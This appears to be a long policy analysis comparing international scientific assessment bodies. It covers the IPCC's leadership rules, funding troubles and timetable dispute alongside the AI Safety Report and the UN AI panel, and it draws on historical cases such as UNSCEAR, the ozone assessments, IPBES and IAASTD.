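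At the IPCC, governments vote on each officer separately. In 2023 Russia's Sergey Semenov lost all four ballots he entered. A Ukrainian candidate also lost, so the war can't fully explain the votes. Separate ballots would have let the Assembly consider Ukraine's objection, but they could also have made each of the 40 scientific appointments a diplomatic contest. An independent committee would handle such complaints better by examining each candidate's interests before the vote and publishing its conclusions.

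### Depending on one scientist

Bengio, who chairs or co-chairs both AI bodies, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on neural networks. A new panel has no record of accurate reports, so a chair of his standing gives officials and other researchers a reason to take it seriously. Good leadership also helps a body work well. John Houghton, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, attributed much of the IPCC's success under Watson to his "great ability, energy, and high integrity".

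But a famous chair often has well-known opinions, and critics can present the body's findings as his own, as the ExxonMobil memo did with Watson. In 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A government that wants faster development could use that letter to dismiss reports from both bodies. The UN panel can answer that 39 other people worked on its text. The AI Safety Report is more exposed to this criticism because its rules let the chair decide the final wording.

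Bengio was still co-chairing the UN panel when it released its brief in late September 2026. If he fell ill or lost his reputation, the panel and the AI Safety Report would both suffer at once. Ressa could continue to lead the panel, but the published rules for the report's first two editions don't provide for a deputy.

Tucker and colleagues have already complained about the influence of individual members. They argue that the panel's July report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covers inequality and the everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth. They write that these priorities "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members", whom they do not name. Their objection is that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its subjects.

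The report takes strong positions on catastrophic risk, which Bengio works on, and on social media manipulation, which Ressa has campaigned against for years. This overlap is hard to interpret. Both may have steered the panel towards their own interests, or the UN may have chosen members who were prominent because they worked on important problems. Tucker and colleagues' criticism that the panel didn't explain its choice of subjects is stronger than their criticism of neglect, since the report discusses unequal access to AI at length. The panel could answer them by publishing the subjects it considered and its reasons for dropping some.

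### Rules for changing leaders

The IPCC's rules helped it through these changes of leadership. The UN AI panel has some of the same protections, but it has published less about how they would work.

| Rule | How it helped the IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Elections normally fall between assessments | Three-year terms, but a report every year |
| Deputies | A vice-chair took over on the day Pachauri resigned | Two co-chairs; room for three vice-chairs, but none listed in September 2026 |
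| Succession | The bureau names an acting chair until governments elect a new one | No published procedure |
| Recusal | Candidates for a post may not preside over the election for it | Members disclose conflicts, but no published rule says when to stand aside |

The bureau also trains possible successors. Pachauri and Lee had both been vice-chairs before they were elected chair. Skea, Krug and van Ypersele all attended the 2015 emergency meeting as bureau members. Governments could therefore judge candidates for chair by their work in less senior bureau posts.

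The IPCC's officers stay in office until the end of the plenary that elects their successors, so a delayed election does not leave it without leaders. The terms of all 40 members of the UN AI panel end on 11 February 2029. If governments had not agreed on the next members by then, the panel would be empty unless the General Assembly extended the current members' terms. Replacing a third of the members each year would avoid this and let new members learn from experienced ones.

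Neither the IPCC's election rules nor the published documents of the two AI bodies set out what happens when a leader faces a serious accusation and refuses to step aside. The IPCC avoided that problem because Pachauri resigned. An AI panel could let its vice-chairs suspend a leader during an independent investigation and have all the members vote on whether the leader should return.

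## What happens when a powerful government opposes, leaves or stops paying

In less than six weeks at the start of 2026, the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC, declined to back the second AI Safety Report and voted against appointing the members of the UN AI panel. Good rules for replacing a chair can't protect a panel from governments that no longer want it, and governments often abandon international organisations. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) counted 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815, of which 218 (39%) had ceased to exist.

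### Which organisations survive

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, organisations with a large and diverse membership were more likely to last, although their members presumably find it harder to agree. She also found that states often create a new organisation when they could have reformed an old one. Her later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies external shocks such as wars as a leading reason organisations cease to exist.

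Debre and Dijkstra (2020) asked whether an organisation's design helps it survive that kind of pressure. In their sample of 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014, the size of the secretariat was the only feature that significantly predicted death. They argue that large bureaucracies cope better with pressure. The cause could also run the other way, because governments give more staff to organisations they value. Organisations with weaker institutions, or whose members wanted different things, were more likely to be replaced by a successor.

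An organisation can also continue to exist formally while doing very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the activity of international economic organisations since 1950. About 52% were working properly, 10% were essentially dead, and 38% were what she calls zombies, which still existed but achieved little. The active ones tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and make policy with some independence. In a 2026 policy brief for the UN University, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and other activities with its own past record, so that a temporary lull isn't mistaken for decline.

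International organisations that lost a dominant regional power tended to survive, according to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, although an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of members that leave. Many of those powers later rejoined, often after reforms. One organisation that did not survive was the African and Malagasy Coffee Organization, which collapsed in 2007 after its leading members left. The data end in 2014, before the United States began leaving large numbers of international bodies.

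These studies apply to the IPCC better than to the AI bodies. The IPCC should benefit from having nearly 200 member governments, but not from its very small secretariat. The withdrawal study counts only organisations that states set up by formal agreement and that have an independent secretariat. The UN AI panel has no member states and borrows its staff from the UN, while the AI Safety Report is a publication with a chair and a support team. Either could end more quietly than a treaty organisation, because no government would have to announce that it was leaving.

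### What the IPCC lost when the United States left

The United States stopped attending IPCC meetings before it left the panel. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reported that it sent nobody to the plenary in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025, the first American absence in the panel's history. Around the same time, NASA ended a contract that paid for part of the technical support unit serving the working group on limiting climate change. Such units organise authors' meetings and manage drafts and review comments. The working group's American co-chair, the NASA scientist Katherine Calvin, did not travel to Hangzhou.

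On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The White House called them "contrary to the interests of the United States" (Ahmed, 2026, *Trump pulls US out of key climate treaty, science body*). The list included the UN climate convention and the two best-known environmental assessment bodies, the IPCC and, according to the Mail & Guardian, the biodiversity panel IPBES.

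The IPCC's clearest loss was money, because the United States had been its biggest funder. Governments give voluntarily to the panel's trust fund, and its UN parent organisations and the climate convention also contribute. The fund pays for meetings, translation and travel for experts from developing countries. In March 2026 Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme, warned that spending had exceeded contributions for several years and that the fund could run out before the seventh assessment was finished, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026).

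The American withdrawal widened the IPCC's funding gap, which had opened earlier. The secretariat showed governments nine scenarios for 2026 to 2029, combining three levels of spending with three levels of income. The cheapest would have moved every meeting online and suspended several activities. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, thought that only the combination of high spending and low contributions would cause serious trouble before the assessment was complete. He said that other countries had filled the gap during Trump's first term and that he saw signs they would do so again. Sweden promised to increase its contribution by 150%.

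By June the IPCC had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. The panel's deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, said this raised "serious concerns" about completing the assessment. Governments often pay late in the year, so the figure doesn't show how large the final shortfall was. But the sums are small for a group of rich countries. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* puts the 2027 budget at about 10 million Swiss francs.

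The IPCC's technical support units rely partly on support from outside the trust fund. In an October 2025 budget paper, the IPCC (2025) thanked 12 governments for supporting the units. These still included the United States, along with China, France, Germany and Japan. This arrangement spreads the cost, but a working group can lose many of its staff if its host government withdraws support.

American scientists can still help write the IPCC's next report without their government. The IPCC's rules let observer organisations nominate authors, and in 2025 a group of American universities formed an alliance to do this. Authors are volunteers, so the US withdrawal does not remove them, although some may now struggle to pay for travel or get leave from a federal laboratory. However, the United States will have no delegate to question the report or approve its summary.

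### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The IPCC's worst problem since 2025 has come from governments that stayed in it. The seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, and more than three years later governments still had not agreed on a timetable for its three working group reports. In earlier cycles they took between seven months and just under two years to agree when the main reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute. Robert Vautard, a French co-chair, recalled in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that they usually approved a timetable in "a matter of minutes".

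The dispute is about the "global stocktake", a review of progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement and use when they set new climate targets. The second stocktake ends at a UN climate summit in November 2028. The scientists who lead the working groups first proposed approving their reports in May, June and July 2028. At a plenary in Lima in October 2025, they offered longer review periods, with the last report due in September 2028. Opponents want two of the reports, on the effects of climate change and on ways to limit it, to appear in 2029, after the stocktake.

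Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) lists the countries on each side at the October 2026 plenary in Addis Ababa. Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026) describes the positions at the climate summit in Turkey a month later. The rough summary below draws on both articles and on Carbon Brief's reporting.

| Position | Main supporters | Main argument |
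|---|---|---|
| All three reports in 2028 | European and many other developed countries, small island states, least developed countries | The stocktake needs current science |
| All three in 2028, with safeguards | Zambia, with similar views from Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo | Separate review periods and more support would let poorer countries take part |
| More time and resources | Kenya, backed by China | Scientists in developing countries need longer to publish and contribute |
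| Two reports in 2029 | Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria, Belarus | Reviewers need more time, and outside negotiations should not set the IPCC's schedule |

The case for delay has some merit. Researchers in poorer countries find it harder to publish in journals, and an early cut-off date excludes work they haven't yet published. Overlapping reviews are also harder on a ministry with two climate specialists than on one with fifty. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, says a very fast process "wouldn't be inclusive".

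The working groups' co-chairs replied that they had deliberately made the reviews overlap so that experts could read related drafts together. Luxembourg pointed out that the new schedule was no faster than the fifth assessment's, which was a fairer comparison than the sixth's because the pandemic had delayed the sixth. Many of the countries with the fewest scientists also support the 2028 date. The Least Developed Countries group said that delay would deprive its members of the evidence they need most, on adaptation and finance.

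Saudi Arabia and Russia earn much of their income from oil and gas, so they have an interest in a stocktake with weaker evidence. Russia's economy ministry rejected this explanation as a "deliberate misrepresentation" and warned that tying the reports to the talks could compromise the IPCC's independence. The political scientist Kari De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the comments about inclusion were legitimate. Obstruction and legitimate concerns are hard to separate because a government that wants to stall will choose the best available argument.

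The March 2026 plenary in Bangkok gives some reason for suspicion. Skea had left the timetable off the provisional agenda because he expected no progress. Saudi Arabia, India and others got it added on the first day, after several small delegations had decided not to come. Saudi Arabia warned that postponing the subject could lead to a meeting at which governments did not approve the budget. The plenary neither settled the timetable nor approved the minutes of its three previous meetings. European governments wanted the minutes to name the countries that had spoken on each side, and Saudi Arabia objected.

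The next plenary, in Addis Ababa, ran past its scheduled end while delegates from poorer countries left to catch flights. Skea suspended it on 16 October without a timetable or a budget. Governments had also discussed paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one. UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock* reported the secretariat's estimate that this could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter. Funding a second delegate would have partly addressed the complaint about inclusion, but governments could not adopt the change without a budget.

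The scientists carried on with the assessment, and nearly 120 of its 664 authors signed an open letter promising to keep working promptly. The scientists had already submitted early drafts of all three reports, following a schedule that governments had considered but never adopted. They could do this because the rival timetables required much the same work until 2027. After that, the timetables differ on when to hold authors' meetings and reviews, so the 2027 budget became part of the dispute.

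Governments resumed the plenary online on 1 December and agreed on that budget early on 4 December, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). They postponed the decision on the timetable again, until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. A French diplomatic source told La Nación that opponents of the 2028 date had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave way when China joined the majority. But governments deferred the money for some of the meetings that the main reports need, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч*.

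The United States took part in none of this. By leaving, it gave up the power to block decisions, a power that Saudi Arabia, India and Russia kept and used. In a body that decides by consensus, a hostile member can do more harm by staying than by leaving, provided that others replace its money.

The IPCC has been able to keep drafting, but it isn't yet clear whether governments will use its work as before. Its first major report of the cycle, on cities, goes to governments at the Singapore meeting. If the other reports miss the stocktake, negotiators will probably rely on sources such as the International Energy Agency and the UN Environment Programme's annual reports, as they partly did last time. Bill Hare, who runs the research institute Climate Analytics, fears this would bring weaker science into the negotiations.

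### Who backs the AI Safety Report

Governments contribute to the AI Safety Report mainly by nominating advisers, so a country can withdraw its support without stopping the report or changing its text.

| Edition | Countries and organisations behind it | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 30 countries, the European Union and the UN | Took part |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD | Took part |
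| Second full edition, February 2026 | About 30 countries and organisations, including Britain, China and the European Union | Declined to back it |

When the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine that the United States had declined to endorse the final version, although US officials had commented on earlier drafts. He would have preferred wider support, but did not think the report depended on it. The administration did not say whether it disliked the findings or simply wanted fewer international commitments. The second explanation fits its decision a month earlier to leave 66 organisations, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

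The American refusal had little visible effect on the text. If Britain stopped supporting the report, it would matter much more, because Britain's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. A change of government or budget cuts could end the project, or at least force Bengio to look for a new host. No treaty or membership agreement obliges the other governments behind the report to take Britain's place.

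### Who pays for the UN AI panel

The UN AI panel depends on existing UN resources and donations. It names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation created by eBay's founder, as its supporters. All three governments voted for the panel's members in February 2026. None of the donations come from a developing country, although developing countries were among the panel's strongest supporters.

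Publishing the donors' names helps readers judge possible influence but doesn't remove that influence. Omidyar Network has supported campaigns to curb the power of large technology companies. A company that disliked the panel's warnings about concentrated power could point to that record, even if nobody at the foundation had seen a draft.

Earmarked gifts, which donors tie to a particular activity, carry a greater risk. A donor that pays only for work on catastrophic risk, or only for work on AI in farming, can change what the panel studies without asking anyone to alter a finding. Its money may also draw staff away from subjects that no donor has chosen. Pooled funding would reduce this risk, because all donors would pay into one account and the panel would decide how to spend it. But some donors would give less if they could not choose the subject, and a panel short of money may prefer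 an earmarked gift to none.

The IPCC pools contributions in a trust fund, which stops donors from paying for particular chapters. But the fund still depends on new contributions every year, and the plenary's control of the budget gave opponents of the timetable leverage. The UN AI panel has no plenary, so no single government can hold up its spending in that way. Multi-year commitments matched to members' terms would protect the panel from sudden changes in funding better than pooling alone.

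The United States can also hurt the panel without singling it out. The US is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget, and when it pays late or withholds money, the whole organisation has to cut back. The panel's rapporteurs and administrators come from UN bodies that must then decide which work to keep. Those bodies might put their own programmes ahead of a panel they don't control.

### The dates that will test the UN AI panel

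| Date | Event | What it will test |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A new UN Secretary-General takes office | Whether the panel keeps its staff and support |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, with the next annual report due | Whether the panel can publish a full assessment on time and governments use it |
| Session opening in September 2027 | General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference | Whether the majority of February 2026 still holds |
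| 11 February 2029 | All 40 members' terms end | Whether the UN can choose their successors in time |

António Guterres promoted the panel and chose its first members. His successor will recommend the next 40, and may care less about AI or face a worse budget. The United States, Russia and China can each veto any candidate for Secretary-General in the Security Council, though they can't veto the list of experts. That veto gives the United States more influence over the panel than it had in the Assembly.

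For the May 2027 report, the panel's members will for the first time have had close to a year to consult outside experts. A strong report would help the panel's supporters when the Assembly considers its future that autumn, while a late or thin one would give governments an excuse to look elsewhere. The United States could not end the panel alone, because the Assembly votes by majority. It would need to persuade many of the 117 countries that voted for the panel's members, or the 72 that recorded no vote.

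The next US president takes office on 20 January 2029, and the members' terms end three weeks later. The UN will have to collect applications and assess candidates while the current administration is still in power, and a new one will have very little time to change the American position. Briefly extending the current terms would give a friendlier president time to nominate candidates, but would also give a hostile one time to organise opposition.

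American policy towards the panel doesn't seem to have changed after the incidents and diplomatic talks of September 2026. By early October, the United States had not publicly withdrawn its objection that the UN had exceeded its mandate. Even an administration newly worried about AI agents could prefer to deal directly with a few governments and companies rather than accept a UN panel.

### Informing other governments without American support

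The United States hosts most of the companies that build frontier AI, so its opposition does more damage to an AI panel than a typical member's would. How much more depends on what other governments need from the panel. A health ministry in Ghana deciding whether to buy an American diagnostic system needs to know how well such systems work in its clinics and languages, and the US government doesn't control most of that evidence. The ministry may also want to know how often the underlying model ignores instructions. For that, the panel depends on what the developer will disclose.

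The panel's two American members have served despite their government's opposition. The panel published its September brief about a failure at OpenAI seven months after the United States voted against its members. Government support would have helped, for example by getting officials who had examined the incident to answer questions, but the panel could write the brief without it.

A panel's findings can also affect American companies through other countries' decisions. If regulators in Europe, India or Brazil use a panel report to decide what to ask about a model before its release, a company that wants to sell there has to answer. This influence is weaker than regulation at home, and a company can delay a product in a small market where regulators ask too much. The influence is greater when many countries ask for the same thing, which is easier if they share an assessment.

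The panel has much less influence over decisions that only the US government can make. Other governments can't inspect an American laboratory without permission, or order it to pause a dangerous training run. An agreement to limit frontier development would need American consent, and US negotiators would be unlikely to base one on a report that their government had rejected. The IPCC faced a milder version of this problem, because although the United States, the largest historical emitter, has repeatedly rejected or left climate agreements, other countries could still use the IPCC's findings to cut their own emissions.

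A rival panel might do more damage than the United States' absence from the UN AI panel. The United States has said it prefers to work with "like-minded nations", and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding about new organisations suggests that governments often act on such preferences. If an American-led group issued its own assessments, with better access to the companies, many governments would have reason to trust it on technical questions. They could also pick whichever report suited them. The UN AI panel could reduce the temptation by inviting American researchers to review its drafts, whatever their government's position, and by publishing their criticisms with its replies.

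## How earlier panels fared when their science was young or disputed

Some people think it is too early for an assessment body on AI. Ho and colleagues expected a shortage of research to hamper the commission they proposed. They noted that 234 scientists had written the IPCC's latest volume on the physical climate from some 14,000 papers, and warned that an AI body would have no equivalent of the "robust climate science discipline to buffer against political interests".

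The IPCC was more than 30 years old when it published that volume. The early reports of older panels are a fairer comparison, because several of those panels also began with thin or disputed evidence.

### Fallout and the rival nuclear powers

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. The UN General Assembly created UNSCEAR, its radiation committee, in 1955. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, three of its 15 member states, were testing nuclear weapons at the time.

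These states also held much of the evidence. The committee did no monitoring of its own and relied on what governments and private bodies sent it. Herran (2013), in *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, writes that the superpowers set up the first global networks for monitoring radioactivity in the late 1940s for military surveillance. He adds that governments used diplomacy and intelligence techniques to try to control the committee's scientific debate and public image.

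Scientists also disagreed about whether low doses were harmful. Studies of Japanese atomic bomb survivors had linked high doses to leukaemia, but fallout gave most people far smaller doses. Some researchers thought any dose did harm, in proportion to its size. Others thought radiation did no harm below a threshold dose.

UNSCEAR's first report, in 1958, estimated the risk both with and without a threshold dose below which radiation causes no harm. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996), the committee considered the two assumptions equally valid for leukaemia. The United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), a working paper by UN staff and some of the committee's experts, shows why the choice mattered for nuclear testing. Without a threshold, each year of testing at the same rate would eventually injure the same number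 of people, however slowly the fallout reached them, but with a threshold, further tests might injure nobody, provided that total exposure stayed below it.

For genetic damage, the paper assumed no threshold and used a simple formula:

N = K × P × D

N is the number of people affected, P is the population and D is the average dose that fallout will eventually give people of reproductive age. K, the harm per unit of dose, was the hardest to estimate. The experts calculated it from the share of births already affected by natural mutations, which they put at 1–4%, and the dose that would double the mutation rate, which they put at 10–100 rem (an old unit of radiation dose). They published the full range of results for K, from 43 to 1,710 people per million for each rem, a 40-fold difference.

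The leukaemia estimate was even more complicated, with 16 steps from strontium-90 in the stratosphere to a dose in the bone marrow, nine of which required an assumption. The experts also wrote that nobody could scientifically predict how many weapons governments would test. They calculated the fallout if tests stopped at the end of 1958 and if they continued another 10, 20 or 30 years. Climate scientists later handled future emissions in much the same way.

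The committee had no time to study this paper before its last session, so it released the paper with a note that the committee had not accepted it. The Secretary-General distributed the paper with the main report on 10 August 1958, according to a United Nations record. Other scientists could therefore check and use the method without mistaking it for an agreed finding.

### How the committee dealt with the politics

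The Soviet Union had announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, while the United States was still testing. At the committee's June session, Soviet delegates proposed that the report call for all nuclear tests to stop immediately. The committee rejected the proposal by ten votes to three, with two abstentions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* (August 1958). An Indian proposal to name nuclear tests as the main source of the current rise in contamination received five votes for, five against and five abstentions.

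The second vote cut across Cold War alliances. The United States and France supported the Indian wording, Britain opposed it and the Soviet Union abstained. The committee recorded both votes in footnotes, so readers could see what it had rejected and how close the votes were.

The members then unanimously adopted a report that came close to a recommendation. It concluded that all steps to reduce people's exposure, including an end to contamination from nuclear explosions, would benefit human health. But it added that decisions about controlling the sources of radiation lay outside the committee's work. The N.Z. Press Association also quoted the report's warnings that the committee might have underestimated or exaggerated the danger of low doses.

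Some scientists objected that the report had treated the two assumptions too evenly. In 1959 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences argued that considerable experimental evidence pointed away from a straight-line relationship, and so presumably towards a threshold. During the 1960s UNSCEAR described the straight-line estimate as an upper limit on the risk. The Institute of Medicine found the question still in dispute in the 1990s, after almost four decades of work by UNSCEAR.

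Governments found the committee useful anyway. A United Nations meeting record shows that in December 1958 several delegations proposed that the General Assembly commend the report and ask the committee to continue. The committee still exists. *UNSCEAR*, an article by the International Atomic Energy Agency, credits the committee's 1958 and 1962 reports with laying the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The treaty allowed underground tests, which suggests that the negotiators cared about fallout. But underground tests were also harder to detect, and public protest and the Cuban missile crisis had made governments keener to agree.

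### The ozone assessments

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, which would destroy ozone. Estimates of the damage varied widely over the next ten years as laboratories made new measurements of the chemical reactions. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual global loss at about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

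An official reading the 1984 report could reasonably have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. The models had left out the reactions that caused most of the loss, which take place on the surface of cloud particles.

Until then, governments had relied on separate national assessments. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that this let each side in the negotiations cite the experts it preferred. The first assessment with broad international authority came out in 1986. Robert Watson, then at NASA, organised it with the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and other agencies, and about 150 scientists from 11 countries took part. Their report established that CFCs were accumulating quickly in the atmosphere and would remain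 there for decades, so waiting for better evidence would do harm.

Scientists needed production figures from CFC manufacturers to estimate emissions. The companies gave their figures to an accounting firm, which published only the totals. This gave researchers usable data without any company having to show its output to competitors. However, the totals left out the Soviet Union and some other producers.

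In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet explained the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators largely set it aside. Two weeks later, researchers announced results from flights over Antarctica that strongly implicated chlorine in causing the hole.

In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists, including one from DuPont, the largest CFC producer, finished re-examining the satellite and ground measurements of ozone. They found that a deteriorating satellite instrument had exaggerated the global loss, but that ozone had still declined over the northern hemisphere. DuPont had told US senators earlier that month that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Nine days after the panel announced its findings, the company promised to stop making CFCs.

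DuPont could not easily dismiss a review that one of its own scientists had helped carry out. It also expected to sell substitutes, so accepting the evidence would cost it less than it would cost a company that had none.

From 1989, separate panels assessed the technology for replacing CFCs. Parson considers them at least as important as the scientific panels. Many of their members worked for companies that used CFCs to clean electronics or make foam, and knew which substitutes worked. Members from rival firms could also challenge each other's claims that something was impossible. The first technology review found that countries could eliminate more than 95% of their use of the main CFCs by 2000. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and later moved the deadline to 1996.

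### The IPCC's first two reports

In 1990 the IPCC could not tell whether people had already warmed the planet, but it was certain that human emissions were increasing greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and that this would cause warming. Its summary on the physical climate sorted claims into those its authors were certain of, those they could calculate with confidence, and those that depended on models or judgement.

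| Subject | 1990 report | 1995 report |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over about a century | 0.3–0.6°C | 0.3–0.6°C |
| Its cause | Could be largely natural, or natural changes could be hiding a larger human effect | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" |
| Main remaining doubt | Unequivocal detection "not likely for a decade or more" | The size of the human influence |
| Best estimate of further warming by 2100 | About 3°C | About 2°C |

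The observed warming was the same in both reports, so the new conclusion came mainly from better comparisons between observations and models. Researchers had added to the models sulphate particles from burning coal and oil, which cool the regions beneath them. The pattern of warming expected from human activity then matched observations more closely. The particles and lower projected emissions also reduced the warming forecast for 2100. The IPCC reported this lower forecast along with the stronger evidence for human influence.

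Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC identified a human influence on the climate. The IPCC did not call that influence "unequivocal" until 2021. Claiming a human influence in 1990 would have gone beyond the evidence, and if the next few years had been cool, critics could have pointed to a serious error. Caution did not fully protect the IPCC, as its 1995 conclusion still led critics to accuse an author of altering the text.

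### IPBES and the value of nature

Even when scientists agree on which species are disappearing, people can still disagree about what nature is worth. By the time governments set up IPBES, the biodiversity panel, many ecologists and economists described nature in terms of "ecosystem services", the benefits it provides to people. For example, a wetland that filters water saves a city the cost of a treatment plant. Bolivia and other critics objected to treating nature as a supplier of services, so the framework that IPBES governments approved in 2013 included terms such as "Mother Earth" alongside the language of services.

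The dispute grew in 2018, when Sandra Díaz, Unai Pascual and colleagues argued in *Science* for a different term, "nature's contributions to people". They wanted more room for culture and Indigenous peoples' knowledge. Robert Costanza, Rudolf de Groot and other leading advocates of ecosystem services replied that the existing idea covered both. Ehsan Masood called the quarrel a battle for "the soul of biodiversity" in *Nature* that year.

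IPBES used the new term in its 2019 global assessment, which became widely known for its estimate that about a million species face extinction. In 2022 it published a separate assessment of the ways people value nature. The experts reviewed more than 50 methods, including market prices, surveys and community rituals, and explained what each could reveal, but did not pick a single correct value. Governments approved the summary more than eight years after they first planned the work.

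This approach might suit disputes over the benefits of AI, where a health ministry and a trade union may agree on what a system does but not on whether it is worth having. It would be less useful for disputes about whether a safety test works, because listing everyone's views would not make the test more reliable.

### Two assessments that governments did not repeat

The governments that had joined the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, although about 1,500 scientists contributed to it and it ran to more than 1,100 pages. The UN Environment Programme had commissioned it, with Watson as chair. The governments had not requested it, and their own scientific advisory body had held its first meeting two months before it came out. This history fits Cash and colleagues' explanation of the governments' response.

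The organisers of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment (2001 to 2005) gave board seats to representatives of the biodiversity convention and other treaties, so these readers could say what they needed before the scientists started writing.

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) had the opposite problem, because many groups cared a great deal about its conclusions. The World Bank and several UN agencies sponsored it, Watson directed it, and about 400 experts wrote its reports. Its bureau had 30 government representatives and 30 people from companies, farmers' organisations, campaign groups and research institutes.

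Monsanto and Syngenta, which sold genetically modified seeds and pesticides, left before the text was final. Their trade association complained that the drafts did not reflect the industry's perspective. A January 2008 editorial in *Nature* called their withdrawal a mistake. At a meeting in Johannesburg that April, 58 governments accepted the findings, but the United States, Canada and Australia did not fully approve the summary and recorded reservations. The dispute was partly about evidence, since the report said that yields from genetically modified crops varied greatly from place to place. It was also about whether farming policy should focus on higher yields and freer trade or on small farmers and the environment.

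The companies' departure gave critics a reason to call the assessment one-sided, although 58 governments still accepted it. IAASTD never produced a second edition. When governments reformed the UN's Committee on World Food Security in 2009, they created a smaller expert panel whose reports do not need government approval.

### Comparing the cases

| Body | Maturity of the science | Who held the data | Who opposed it | Key procedure | Outcome |
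|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR, 1958 | Early monitoring of fallout; low-dose harm disputed | Governments, including nuclear powers | Supporters of a threshold; the Soviet Union wanted a call to end tests | Estimates under both assumptions; votes in footnotes | Committee continued; its work informed the test ban |
| Ozone assessments, 1986–1989 | Unstable forecasts; Antarctic hole unexplained at first | Space agencies, universities and CFC makers | CFC makers, until 1988 | A joint assessment, then separate technology panels | Governments agreed to cut and then phase out CFCs |
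| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | Warming measured; cause unclear | Mostly public laboratories and weather services | Oil exporters and industry lobbies | Claims sorted by certainty; government approval | Informed the climate convention; panel continued |
| IPBES on values, 2013–2022 | Large literature; rival schools | Researchers, governments and local communities | Critics and defenders of ecosystem services | A review of many kinds of value | Governments approved the summary; panel continued |
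| Global Biodiversity Assessment, 1995 | Large but patchy literature | Universities, museums and public agencies | Little organised opposition | Expert review without a request from governments | Intended readers largely ignored it |
| IAASTD, 2008 | Established farm science; disputed policy | Public institutes and seed companies | Monsanto, Syngenta and three governments | Governments and interest groups shared the bureau | 58 governments accepted it; no second edition |

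UNSCEAR, the ozone panels and the IPCC all lasted despite large gaps in their early evidence. The Global Biodiversity Assessment and IAASTD had far more research to draw on, but they had other problems and ended after one edition. The Global Biodiversity Assessment's main readers had not asked for it, and IAASTD lost important companies and the full support of three large food exporters.

The early panels also benefited because governments could make some decisions without the missing number. A government could decide to reduce fallout without knowing whether K was 43 or 1,710, and could limit CFCs before anyone had explained the Antarctic ozone hole. A panel on AI can be equally useful on questions such as whether companies should report serious incidents. It would be much less help to a government that would pause AI development only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 5%, because expert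 estimates range from far below that figure to far above it.

Ho and colleagues' worry about the lack of an established discipline is still partly justified. The early panels used older sciences to assess new dangers. Geneticists had known since the 1920s that X-rays cause mutations, and physicists had studied the greenhouse effect since the nineteenth century. Researchers on the risks of frontier AI have a shorter record to build on and no agreed unit of danger comparable to a rem or a degree of warming.

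### Limits of the comparison

Six cases are too few to separate the effect of immature science from the effects of money, timing and politics. The cases are also not independent, because organisers copied one another and Watson held senior positions in five of the six bodies. He chaired the IPCC only after its first two reports, and chaired IPBES from 2016 to 2019. He was involved in both successes and failures, which suggests that one capable scientist could not make up for a weak mandate.

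Historians also have more reason to study bodies that lasted. Scholars have written whole books about the IPCC, but few study panels that governments discussed and never created, or that another organisation absorbed. In 2018, for example, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. It began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, and in 2024 its members merged its work with that of the OECD. If immature science often stops panels before they publish anything, a comparison of published assessments will miss those failures.

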